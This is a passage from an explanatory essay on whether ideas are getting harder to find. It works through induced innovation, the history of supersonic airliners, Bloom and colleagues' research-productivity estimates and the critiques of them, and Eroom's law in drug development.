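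David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) uses American patents from 1970 to 1994 on ways of supplying or saving energy. Oil prices jumped twice in the 1970s, mostly for political reasons, and the higher prices made these inventions more valuable. Popp also estimated how much useful knowledge earlier patents had built up for each technology. He gave a patent more weight if later inventors cited it often, and less as it became out of date.

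A 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised the share of patents going to these technologies by about 3.5 percent, and more than half of that effect arrived within five years. This effect is fairly modest. If it held for much larger price changes, doubling the price of energy would raise the share by a little under 30 percent. Inventors also patented more when the existing stock of knowledge was more useful, and leaving that stock out of the calculation distorted the estimated effect of prices. Popp's result is hard to reconcile with either Kuznets or Schmookler alone.

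### Fewer attempts or poorer returns

Kuznets and Schmookler can both be right, because a shrinking market reduces research effort, while using up the possibilities makes research less productive. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Schmookler thought patents a better measure of inventive activity than of its economic results. A fall in railway patents after 1912 is therefore evidence that people made fewer attempts to invent, but it doesn't show whether each attempt still achieved as much.

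A footnote to Schmookler's railway chapter contains the start of a test for telling falling demand from used-up ideas. Suppose the average invention costs $1 million to make, whatever the size of the industry. If the railways spend $1 billion a year, an invention that cuts their costs by 0.1 percent pays for itself in a year. If they spend only $200 million, it has to cut costs by 0.5 percent. Falling demand should therefore lead to fewer inventions, but each should on average save a larger percentage. If ideas are being used up, the average improvement should instead get smaller or more expensive to find.

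From 1870 to 1938, the number of important railway inventions on Schmookler's list stayed between 10 and 19 in every nine-year period, while railway patents climbed to a peak and then fell. Important inventions per patent probably declined before 1912, which is consistent with fishing-out, and may have recovered afterwards, which is consistent with the footnote. This evidence is weak, because historians who compile such lists may include a similar number of inventions from each period for balance.

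Patents per unit of research are easier to count than improvement per unit of research, and the two don't always change in the same way. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tracked patenting by all American companies over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input were rising. Neither weak demand nor a general shortage of patentable ideas would cause that rise by itself. Drug research followed a different pattern, with companies spending more for decades while each new drug cost more to develop.

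### Airliner speed since 1958

Airliner speed has hardly changed since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and drag, demand and law have all contributed. Some attempts to fly faster avoided one of these obstacles, so we can partly separate their effects.

An aircraft in level flight needs as much lift as it weighs, and its engines have to overcome the drag that comes with that lift. A large ordinary airliner gets about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag. Air speeds up as it passes over the wing, so when the aircraft reaches about 85 percent of the speed of sound, some of this air is already moving faster than sound, shock waves form there, and drag rises steeply. Above the speed of sound, shock waves form around the whole aircraft. Concorde got only about 7 units of lift per unit of drag at its cruising speed, so its engines had to push about 2.4 times as hard for each tonne of aircraft.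 They made up part of the difference by turning a larger share of the fuel's energy into useful work than ordinary jet engines did, because the same thrust does more work each second at a higher speed. But Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747.

Drag makes flying faster more expensive, but it does not set a ceiling on speed in this range, since military aircraft have flown at three times the speed of sound. Each increase in speed is also worth less to the passenger than the last, because flight time is distance divided by speed. On a 3,000-mile route, going from 250 to 500 miles per hour saves six hours, going from 500 to 1,000 saves three, and the next doubling saves an hour and a half. Flying faster does not shorten the time spent at airports. Passengers can therefore lose interest in further speed even if they value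 an hour as highly as ever, or more highly as their incomes rise.

Concorde cut the flight between London and New York from about seven hours to three and a half. If a ticket costs $4,000 more, only passengers who value an hour at more than about $1,140 will buy it. Some passengers paid the higher fare, but too few to fill a large fleet. In January 1973 the American airlines Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy the aircraft. Only British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the countries that built it, put it into regular service, with 14 aircraft between them. The two governments had paid for its development, which a company interested only in sales would have been unlikely to do on those terms.

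The American ban of 1973 then closed most overland routes. The boom from a supersonic aircraft at 50,000 feet reaches a strip of ground about 50 miles wide, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles would disturb millions of people. The ban also made flights over the sea more expensive, because manufacturers had to recover their development costs from fewer sales. If development costs $10 billion, each aircraft has to bring in $20 million towards it if 500 are sold, but $200 million if the ban cuts sales to 50.

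The ban can't be the whole explanation, however. It left the North Atlantic open, and Concorde still sold badly. It also didn't affect Boeing's Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and made no boom, but airlines preferred the cheaper, slower design. These cases suggest that fuel and the limited value of the time saved would have kept most airliners slow even without the ban, although they can't show how many supersonic aircraft airlines would have bought if overland routes had been open.

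Attempts to build faster airliners became rarer, even though they had not become less productive in terms of speed. Concorde more than doubled the speed of ordinary jets in a single project. But Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers only briefly in the late 1970s, and no manufacturer has since put a faster airliner into service.

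The ban also discouraged research on reducing the boom. It forbade supersonic speed over land whatever the noise on the ground, so a builder who made a quieter aircraft gained no new routes. Two recent aircraft show that quieter supersonic flight may be possible. In January 2025 the XB-1, a test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic, flew slightly faster than sound over California, and the company reported that no boom reached the ground. The flight relied on warmer air lower down, which can bend a weak shock wave back upwards. NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a long, thin shape intended to spread out the shock waves so that people below hear a soft thump.

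In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a limit on ground pressure that would reward such designs, but the 1973 ban stands until a final rule takes effect, and other countries would keep their own bans. Bending the shock wave upwards works only up to about 1.3 times the speed of sound, and only in favourable weather. At that speed a flight from New York to Los Angeles would take a little under three hours instead of about four and a half, and airlines would have to find out how much passengers will pay to save that time.

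## What falling research productivity does and does not show

Only a few companies have tried to build a faster airliner, so a historian can study each attempt. For chips or cancer treatments, where thousands of projects contribute to progress, economists instead compare total research effort with total improvement. In the best-known comparison, published in its final form in 2020, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen sharply almost everywhere they looked.

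"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests an assumption made in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing by a constant percentage each year. If that were true, permanently doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

### How the calculation works

Chips are the simplest case. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* describes how Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measured the research effort behind this growth. They collected the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies, used each company's share of patents in semiconductors to estimate how much of it went to chips, and then made their usual wage adjustment. Effort rose eighteenfold while the growth rate stayed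 the same, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its starting level.

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured improvement as growth in American yields, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They counted research effort as either work on better seeds alone or work on both seeds and crop protection. For diseases, they compared the estimated years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on each disease, since spending figures for single diseases are hard to find.

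To measure progress across the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. They measured effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research spending but also includes software, books and films. The table gives their results. Where a cell has two figures, they come from the two measures of effort.

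| What improves | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or rising |
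| Survival of all cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | 116 or 12 |
| Survival of breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% or −10.1% | 11 or 7 |
| Survival of heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | 19 or 10 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall. The rest comes from the added research effort, which did not make the economy grow faster. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

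The table also contains exceptions. Cotton research became more productive on the broader measure of effort. Cancer research became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity declined, so research in a field can get easier for a while.

The company figures are the least convincing. Bloom and colleagues began with 15,128 American companies that reported research spending, but only 469 had usable sales figures across three decades. Among those, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Sales growth is a poor measure of a company's ideas, since a company that already has most of its market will grow slowly however inventive it is. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a company's sales shrank, reasoning that innovation does not cause sales to shrink. When they included such companies and counted their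 growth as 1 percent, research productivity still fell by a factor of 7.9.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" still finds falling research productivity under several other assumptions. When the number of researchers is raised to the three-quarter power to allow for duplicated work, research productivity halves every 17 years instead of 13 in the whole economy, and every 14 years instead of 10 in chips. Graduates may also have become less able on average as more people went to university. Adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this reduces the yearly fall for chips from 6.8 to 5.8 percent. When researchers in other rich countries are counted as well, the fall in research productivity for the whole economy is about as large or larger.

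The direction of these results is much more certain than their size. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of chip researchers had grown by a factor of more than 75, while their narrowest later count gives a factor of about 8. Even by the lowest estimate, the same percentage gain took about eight times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

### Why chips fell faster than most

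Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips were also improving far faster. Bloom and colleagues account for this by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly improvement. For chips, that is 7 percent over 35 percent, or 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5 percent over 1.5 percent, or more than 3, and their table gives 3.4. In the earlier equation for new ideas, this ratio equals 1 − *φ* when researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

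On these figures, each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by about 13 percent, while a doubling of the economy's productivity would cut it to roughly a tenth. Chip research lost productivity quickly because companies invested heavily in it and so doubled density more than twenty times in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies did this because computers are useful in almost every industry, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost.

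A steep yearly fall in research productivity can therefore be a sign of strong demand and rapid progress. The fall in research productivity with each doubling of performance is a better measure of how exhausted a field is.

### One number for several causes

Neither figure identifies the cause of the decline. Research productivity is the product of three quantities that Bloom and colleagues do not observe separately:

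research productivity = attempts per unit of effort × successes per attempt × percentage gain per success

Suppose a laboratory with a budget of $10 million makes ten attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success improves the product by 2 percent. Each later row of the table changes one of these numbers.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success | Gain per success | Yearly improvement |
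|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Product nears a physical ceiling | 10 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Easier ideas run out | 10 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Each change means redesigning other parts | 5 | 10% | 2% | 1% |

Research productivity halves in all three cases. It would also halve if the burden of knowledge doubled the number of people each attempt needed. The causes overlap more in real technologies than in the table, because fishing-out can make gains smaller as well as rarer, and interdependence can cause more attempts to fail.

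Demand can also affect measured research productivity, although it normally works by changing research effort. When output is measured by sales growth, as in the company data, a company's research looks unproductive if people no longer want its product. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established companies may spend more on research meant to protect their market position, and that a decline in basic research may have hurt later work.

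*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The engine may be wearing out, but the car may also be going uphill or have turned onto a rougher road. The essay's more technical point is that the same growth figures fit many combinations of assumptions. Growth stays constant while effort rises as long as

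*β* = *δ* × *σ* × (growth in effort ÷ growth in productivity)

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, *δ* measures how much extra researchers increase the production of ideas, and *σ* measures how much ideas raise output. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year and productivity by about 1.5 percent, so the ratio in brackets is about 2.9. If *δ* and *σ* are both 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume in their main calculation, *β* is 2.9. If both are one-half, *β* is only 0.7 and most of the decline comes from something else. In their check with the three-quarter power, they vary *δ* but not *σ*.

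### The choice of yardstick

Near a physical ceiling, percentage growth falls even if researchers are as effective as ever. For example, if performance cannot exceed 100, and each round of research costs the same and closes half of the remaining gap, each round brings a smaller percentage gain than the last.

| Round | Performance | Percentage growth | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | | 50 |
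| 1 | 75 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 17% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 7% | 6.25 |

By Bloom and colleagues' method, research productivity falls sevenfold between the first round and the third, but measured by the share of the gap that each round closes, it does not change. The better measure depends on what people want from the technology. If the numbers are the percentage of a factory's output that passes inspection, the owner's sales grow by 50, 17 and then 7 percent, while the amount of scrap halves each round. Similarly, the recent rise in the record efficiency of silicon solar cells closed nearly half of the gap to the ceiling but raised efficiency by only 3.6 percent.

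Where engineers know the ceiling, they can measure how much effort it takes to halve the gap between current performance and that ceiling. If each halving takes the same effort, the ceiling alone explains the falling percentage gains. If each halving takes more effort than the last, as in the search model with a uniform pool, research has also become harder in some other way. Nobody can do this for national income or life expectancy, because nobody knows their ceilings.

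The economist Brad DeLong (2017) raised the general problem in a short comment within weeks of the 2017 paper. He accepted that growth was getting harder by the paper's measure, which relates the number of researchers to percentage change, but asked why that should be the benchmark.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, showed that research productivity can rise or fall over the same history, depending on how an idea is defined. If an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because by 2014 chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year as in 1971.

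Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the definition of output from case to case. For life expectancy, the paper counts years gained, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly steady number of years. But crop yields and American productivity have also risen in roughly straight lines, and for those the paper uses percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the definition to fit the historical trend makes output look constant in every field, so research productivity must fall wherever the number of researchers rises.

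Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because it underlies more than a century of rising living standards in countries like the United States. In the 2017 paper, they wrote that this convention is standard in growth theory and fits the patent record for most of the twentieth century. They also argued that straight-line growth strengthens their case, because a field that needs ever more researchers just to add the same amount each year is even further from exponential growth.

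That last argument is good, and it narrows the dispute. When a quantity rises by the same amount every year while research effort multiplies, each researcher contributes less in both units and percentages. This is true of the American economy and most of the crops. Among the main cases, the choice of measure reverses the result only for chips.

Guzey and colleagues find rising research productivity for life expectancy only by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before. On that assumption, medical research became about 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006. The assumption is reasonable, because the risk of death climbs steeply in old age. But it builds the growing difficulty into the definition of an idea, and each extra year of life still takes more research than it used to.

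Percentage growth is a sensible benchmark for people who want incomes to keep rising at the rate they are used to, but it is less useful for judging a single technology.

### Whether researchers or research got worse

Productivity statistics may be the wrong evidence for judging technological progress. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, but Guzey and colleagues point out that over the same period the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's productivity was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Total factor productivity reflects recessions and badly allocated capital as well as technology, and it largely misses free services such as Wikipedia.

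These are strong reasons not to use productivity growth over a single decade as a measure of invention, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt the decline in research productivity since the 1930s. If research productivity had stayed constant, 23 times the research effort should have brought 23 times the growth, or about 35 percent a year based on the average rate of 1.5 percent. The unmeasured value of free websites can't plausibly account for a gap that large.

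The figure for chips is easier to attack, and Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could reverse it:

1. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the eighteenfold rise in effort to eightfold, as one of Bloom and colleagues' own estimates does.
2. If companies now use semiconductors for twice as many things, only half of that research concerns transistor density, which leaves a fourfold rise.
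3. If the most gifted engineers moved to software and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears.
4. If older, more bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, effective effort has halved.

Guzey and colleagues offer the exercise only to show how fragile the estimate is, and do not believe that effort really stayed constant. The exercise relies on choosing four adjustments that all lower the estimate, and a different count can raise it, as the 2017 draft did. The blog Nintil reaches a related conclusion because Intel's spending strongly affects the result. It suggests that some companies may have become worse at research even if ideas have not become harder to find.

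If lost talent and slower companies explain the fall in research productivity, as in this exercise, a research budget still produces less, but the cause is the people doing the research rather than harder problems. This matters a great deal for a forecast, because a company can hire better engineers or reorganise, but it cannot replenish used-up ideas.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, examine the talent explanation for the whole economy. People who are especially good at research tend to choose it as a career, so as researchers become a larger share of all workers, employers have to recruit people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model of this choice to data on earnings in different sectors and conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially and that this accounts for much of the decline in research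 productivity.

A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ability follows the Pareto distribution from the search models, with exponent 2, and research employs the most able people. If research grows from 1 percent of the workforce to 4 percent, the average ability of researchers halves. Four times as many researchers then supply only twice as much total ability, so output per researcher halves even though no problem has become harder.

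Bloom and colleagues adjusted for wages to account for differences in researchers' ability, but this works only as far as pay follows ability. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, who recalled that even in high school he could design computers with half as many chips as the ones companies were selling. In 1976 Hewlett-Packard paid him about $25,000, only 22 percent more than the average male graduate earned. Competition for staff also distorts the figures. When a sector raises pay to attract people from other careers, the researchers it already employs get the increase too, so spending grows faster than the total ability of its researchers.

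Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional. The share of the workforce in research cannot grow for ever, and once it settles, researchers' average ability should stop falling. The long-run outlook would then be better than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. In their model, growth eventually equals the growth in research effort divided by *β*. If effort grows by 1 percent a year, a *β* of 3.4 gives growth of about 0.3 percent. But if half of the measured decline is due to the changing mix of researchers, *β* is 1.7 and growth is about 0.6 percent.

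### Patents, and an earlier false alarm

Economists can count patents to measure ideas without relying on productivity statistics, but they have misread these counts before. The number of patents that the United States granted each year fell from about 78,000 in 1971 to about 49,000 in 1979. In a 1990 survey of patent statistics, the economist Zvi Griliches traced the fall to the Patent Office's budget, although it had looked as if inventors were running out of ideas.

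Inventors kept filing roughly 100,000 applications a year throughout the 1970s, but the patent office had fewer examiners, and in 1979 it ran short of money to print the patents it had approved. Grants recovered to about 62,000 in 1980. Griliches also doubted that the longer decline in patents per research dollar showed diminishing returns, because he thought the meaning of a patent had changed over time.

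In recent decades, by contrast, Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research rose among American companies. Their 2026 paper separates two steps that Bloom and colleagues' calculation combines, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They find no general deterioration in the first step, measured by patents. A given percentage increase in a company's research spending brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to.

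The second step also seems not to have weakened. Fort and colleagues find that companies whose patenting grows faster also raise their output per worker faster, and that this relationship has been fairly steady. The part of company growth that patents do not explain has declined. They conclude that innovation contributes as much to growth as it did four decades ago, and that something else has slowed.

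This evidence is more direct than national statistics because it follows individual companies, but it depends on a patent representing the same amount of invention throughout. If every company began to file two patents where it would once have filed one, patents per research dollar would double without any extra ideas. The relationship between growth in patents and growth in productivity would not change, because doubling every company's total would not affect the growth rates. Griliches's warning applies here as much as to the 1970s, except that the error would now make research look more productive than it is.

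The finding is also compatible with a fall in research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. If 10 percent more patents always bring the same gain in productivity, a company that files 10 patents a year needs one extra patent to get that gain, while a company that files 100 needs ten. Each extra patent therefore raises productivity by a smaller percentage as the total grows, even though the relationship between the two growth rates stays the same.

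An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead of harder to find, in which case more research would not fix slow growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers could make up for the lower gains per researcher. If Fort and colleagues are right, those researchers would produce more patents, but whatever has slowed the rest of company growth would remain.

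## Telling the causes apart: the case of new medicines

Research productivity can fall for many reasons, but the four causes should differ in other observable ways. The table compares the causes on five of these.

| Observation | Physical ceiling | Fishing-out | Rising interdependence | Shrinking demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | may stay high | may stay high | may stay high | falls |
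| Gap to a known bound | small | any size | any size | any size |
| Cost of fitting in each change | no rise | no rise | rises | no rise |
| Response to a larger market | almost no extra improvement | more improvement, at a rising cost | more improvement, at a high cost | improvement recovers, at about the old cost |
| Response to a new tool or new science | little, unless it offers a method outside the bound | a burst of progress that later fades | little, unless it makes redesign or testing cheaper | little, unless it makes projects cheap enough to pay |

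A small gap to a known bound points to a physical ceiling, and a rising cost of fitting in changes points to interdependence. The other observations are less specific. High research effort counts against shrinking demand but fits the other three causes equally well. A larger market should bring some extra improvement under both fishing-out and interdependence, so it cannot distinguish between them. A revival after a new tool arrives is compatible with any of the four causes, so an analyst has to find out what the tool did. For example, the testing robot that reopened a fished-out search could also make projects profitable in a market that had become too small for them.

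New medicines are a good case for trying out these predictions, because the decline in research productivity was long and steep and then stopped.

### Sixty years of decline

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a financial analyst who followed drug companies, published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* with three colleagues. They divided the number of new drugs approved each year by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 7 percent a year. They named the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

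According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a billion dollars bought about a hundredth as many new drugs by 2010 as in 1950. The number of approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 without falling overall, while spending per drug climbed.

Some of the hundredfold fall comes from adjusting for inflation instead of researchers' wages. If wages outpaced prices by 1.5 percent a year, they grew 2.4-fold after inflation over the sixty years, and research productivity fell about 40-fold. Approvals are also an uneven measure of output because, as Scannell points out, an approval today is not the same as one in the 1960s, and a few drugs, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, are worth far more than the rest.

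These figures already weaken two of the four causes. Research effort grew enormously, so demand for new drugs did not shrink across the industry. No known physical ceiling applies either. Scannell notes that the number of compounds chemists could make is practically infinite, and that there seem to be plenty of unexploited biological targets. A single disease can have a ceiling, because if a drug already cures 95 of every 100 patients, a perfect successor could cure only five more. But research has moved towards diseases such as advanced cancers and Alzheimer's, where treatments are nowhere near such a ceiling.

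Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes of their own: stricter regulation, loose spending, better existing drugs and reliance on brute-force screening. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still considers them broadly right for the period up to 2010.

### Regulation and loose spending

The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Trials also became much more expensive. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, put the cost of a trial at $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and at up to $500,000 now, according to *AI Versus Eroom's Law* in the investor's newsletter The Century of Biology. He did not say how much of the increase came from regulation.

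In a company's accounts, stricter regulation looks like rising interdependence, because the money goes into proving that a drug can safely enter the body rather than into finding it. The human body is an interdependent system, and a compound meant for one protein often affects others, but the body has not become more interdependent since 1950. Instead, people have become less willing to accept risk, so regulation fits none of the four causes. Scannell would now rename this cause of the slowdown, because he thinks regulators reflect what society expects. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors could treat patients as experimental material.

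Loose spending doesn't fit any of the four causes either. Drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, and companies often responded to problems by adding money and staff. This lowers measured research productivity even if ideas are as plentiful as ever. Pauly and Myers found a pattern of this kind in *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*. The industry's fixed costs rose, but an extra dollar of research still brought as much as before. Suppose a company pays $1 billion a year in fixed costs and $1 billion for each drug, so five drugs cost $6 billion. If its fixed costs rise to $5 billion, the same five drugs cost $10 billion, but a sixth would still cost $1 billion.

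Strong demand can lower research productivity in another way, which the economist David Ricardo described for farming two centuries ago. When people want more grain, farmers bring poorer land into use, and the average harvest per acre falls although the best fields are as fertile as ever. A growing market also makes it worthwhile for drug companies to pursue weaker projects. Myers and Pauly (2019), in *Endogenous productivity of demand‐induced R&D*, tested this with changes in demand that the companies had not caused. They found that growing demand explains a large part of the growth in research spending over three decades, roughly half according to the working-paper version.

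Their 2019 paper is less reassuring about research itself than the earlier one. A given percentage increase in spending still raised output by about the same percentage, as Fort and colleagues found for patents. But any given level of spending produced considerably less output than before, so something besides growing demand was making research less productive.

### When the old drugs are good and cheap

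Competition from good existing drugs is the hardest of these explanations to classify. Scannell and his colleagues compared it to writing songs for listeners who already own everything by the Beatles. As in the search models, each good drug raises the standard for the next, which is a form of fishing-out.

The price of an old drug also affects investment in new ones. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, often at about 10 percent of the original price. Suppose a blood-pressure drug costs $1,000 a year, and a new one works slightly better, which insurers value at an extra $100 a year. They will pay up to $1,100 for the new drug. Once generic copies of the old drug cost $100, they will pay at most $200. The new drug is as easy to discover as before, and insurers still value the improvement at $100, but its maker can now earn over 80 percent less, so investors have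 little reason to fund it.

Once a disease has cheap generics, demand for better drugs falls, because further improvement is worth less to the people who would pay for the research. The industry's total research spending need not fall, since companies can work on other diseases. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 percent. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. As more diseases acquired cheap and effective treatments, research moved to those that earlier attempts had failed to treat.

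Shifting research to harder diseases can by itself make research productivity fall sharply. Suppose a company finds one drug for every $100 million it spends on infections and one for every $1 billion it spends on dementia. If generics make new infection drugs unprofitable and the company switches to dementia, it finds 90% fewer drugs per dollar, although neither disease has become harder to treat. In the industry's totals, falling demand for some kinds of drug therefore looks like high effort and poor results. An analyst can detect it only by separating the figures by disease.

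The sudden increase in demand from Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans insurance for prescription drugs, helps to tell the causes apart. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* reports that companies then developed more biotechnology products for the illnesses of old age, in line with Acemoglu and Linn's finding that larger markets attract more drugs. Most of the increase was in diseases that already had several treatments. There was no increase in products for rare diseases, or in those that the FDA reviewed faster because they might meet a serious need.

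Research on diseases already well served by drugs responded to money, as we would expect if falling demand slows progress. For other diseases, a shortage of good ideas or reliable tests is a more likely obstacle than weak demand. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new insurance may have enlarged the market most for diseases that already had drugs.

### Better tests or more candidates

Between 1950 and 2010, the tools of drug discovery improved about as fast as computer chips. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that after the 1980s and 1990s chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. The cost of automated screening, which tests huge collections of compounds against a protein, fell tenfold from the mid-1990s onward. If companies had mainly lacked candidate molecules, these gains should have led to a sharp rise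 in new drugs.

One reason they did not is that finding a candidate is a small part of the cost of developing a drug. A 2024 report for the American health department, which The Century of Biology cites, estimates that laboratory and animal work accounts for 7 percent of out-of-pocket development costs and the three phases of human trials for about 68 percent. By the reasoning that Brooks applied to software, making the laboratory and animal work free would save only 7 percent. Choosing better candidates could save much more. Only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, and failures account for about three-quarters of development costs. Doubling the success rate would roughly halve the number of drugs that companies have to test in humans for each approval.

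Scannell and Bosley modelled how a company chooses drug candidates. Each candidate has a true score, which is its effect in patients, and a test score from a laboratory model such as a cell culture or a sick mouse. The company picks the candidates with the highest test scores. The correlation between the two scores measures the laboratory model's predictive validity. If the correlation is 1, the test ranks candidates in the order of their effects in patients, and if it is 0, choosing by test score is no better than choosing at random.

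If test scores and true scores both follow a bell curve, a candidate's expected true score is its test score times the correlation between the two, with scores measured in standard deviations above the average. A company that keeps the best 1 in 1,000 candidates sets its cut-off at a test score of 3.09. The cut-off rises to 3.72 for the best 1 in 10,000 and to 4.26 for the best 1 in 100,000. The table gives the expected true score of a candidate that just passes.

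| Correlation | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 1.24 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 2.13 |

If the correlation is 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the expected score from 1.24 to 1.49, while increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead raises the score to 1.55. If the correlation is 0.2, increasing it by 0.1 raises the expected score more than testing a hundred times as many candidates does.

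Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of chosen candidates that turn out to be good, which is closer to what companies care about, and reached the same conclusion. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in the number tested, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold change. They think many drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to detect.

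Adding tests does not make up for poor ones. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. Finding one good candidate means screening 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests that have correlations of 0.7, and 70 with three that have correlations of 0.6. The single test also passes a smaller proportion of bad candidates.

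These results hold for a mathematical model, and most of the other distributions that Scannell and Bosley tried give similar ones. To explain the decline, they hypothesize that companies have used up the laboratory models that predict well. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure were good predictors of what would work in people, so they led to effective drugs. When those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to keep using the models that had found them. The models still in use are for diseases that remain untreated, often because the models are poor. The resulting fall in average predictive validity could have cancelled out the gains in speed.

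On this account, the scarce resource is reliable tests, not promising compounds. This is a kind of fishing-out, but it avoids the circular reasoning involved in calling ideas "easy", because researchers could in principle measure how well a test's results correlate with results in patients. In practice they rarely can, since nobody can give thousands of candidates to patients to check a mouse model. Scannell and Bosley therefore have no historical record showing that the tests' average validity fell. If existing treatments improved, an unchanged test would also look worse, because fewer candidates would count as good.

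Companies also have little incentive to build better tests. Scannell told Lubroth that cancer researchers know their models are poor. But once a company publishes early trial results, rivals can work on the same target without having paid for the model that identified it. Better tests may be rare partly because nobody can earn enough from them, even though they would be worth a great deal to the industry.

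### The upturn after 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues analysed the change in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), summarising that paper in *Journal Club*, write that costs appeared to have stabilised over the previous ten years. In his essay, Scannell reports that annual approvals roughly doubled after 2010 and describes a modest rise in drugs per billion dollars, but he later told Lubroth that the number per billion had been flat.

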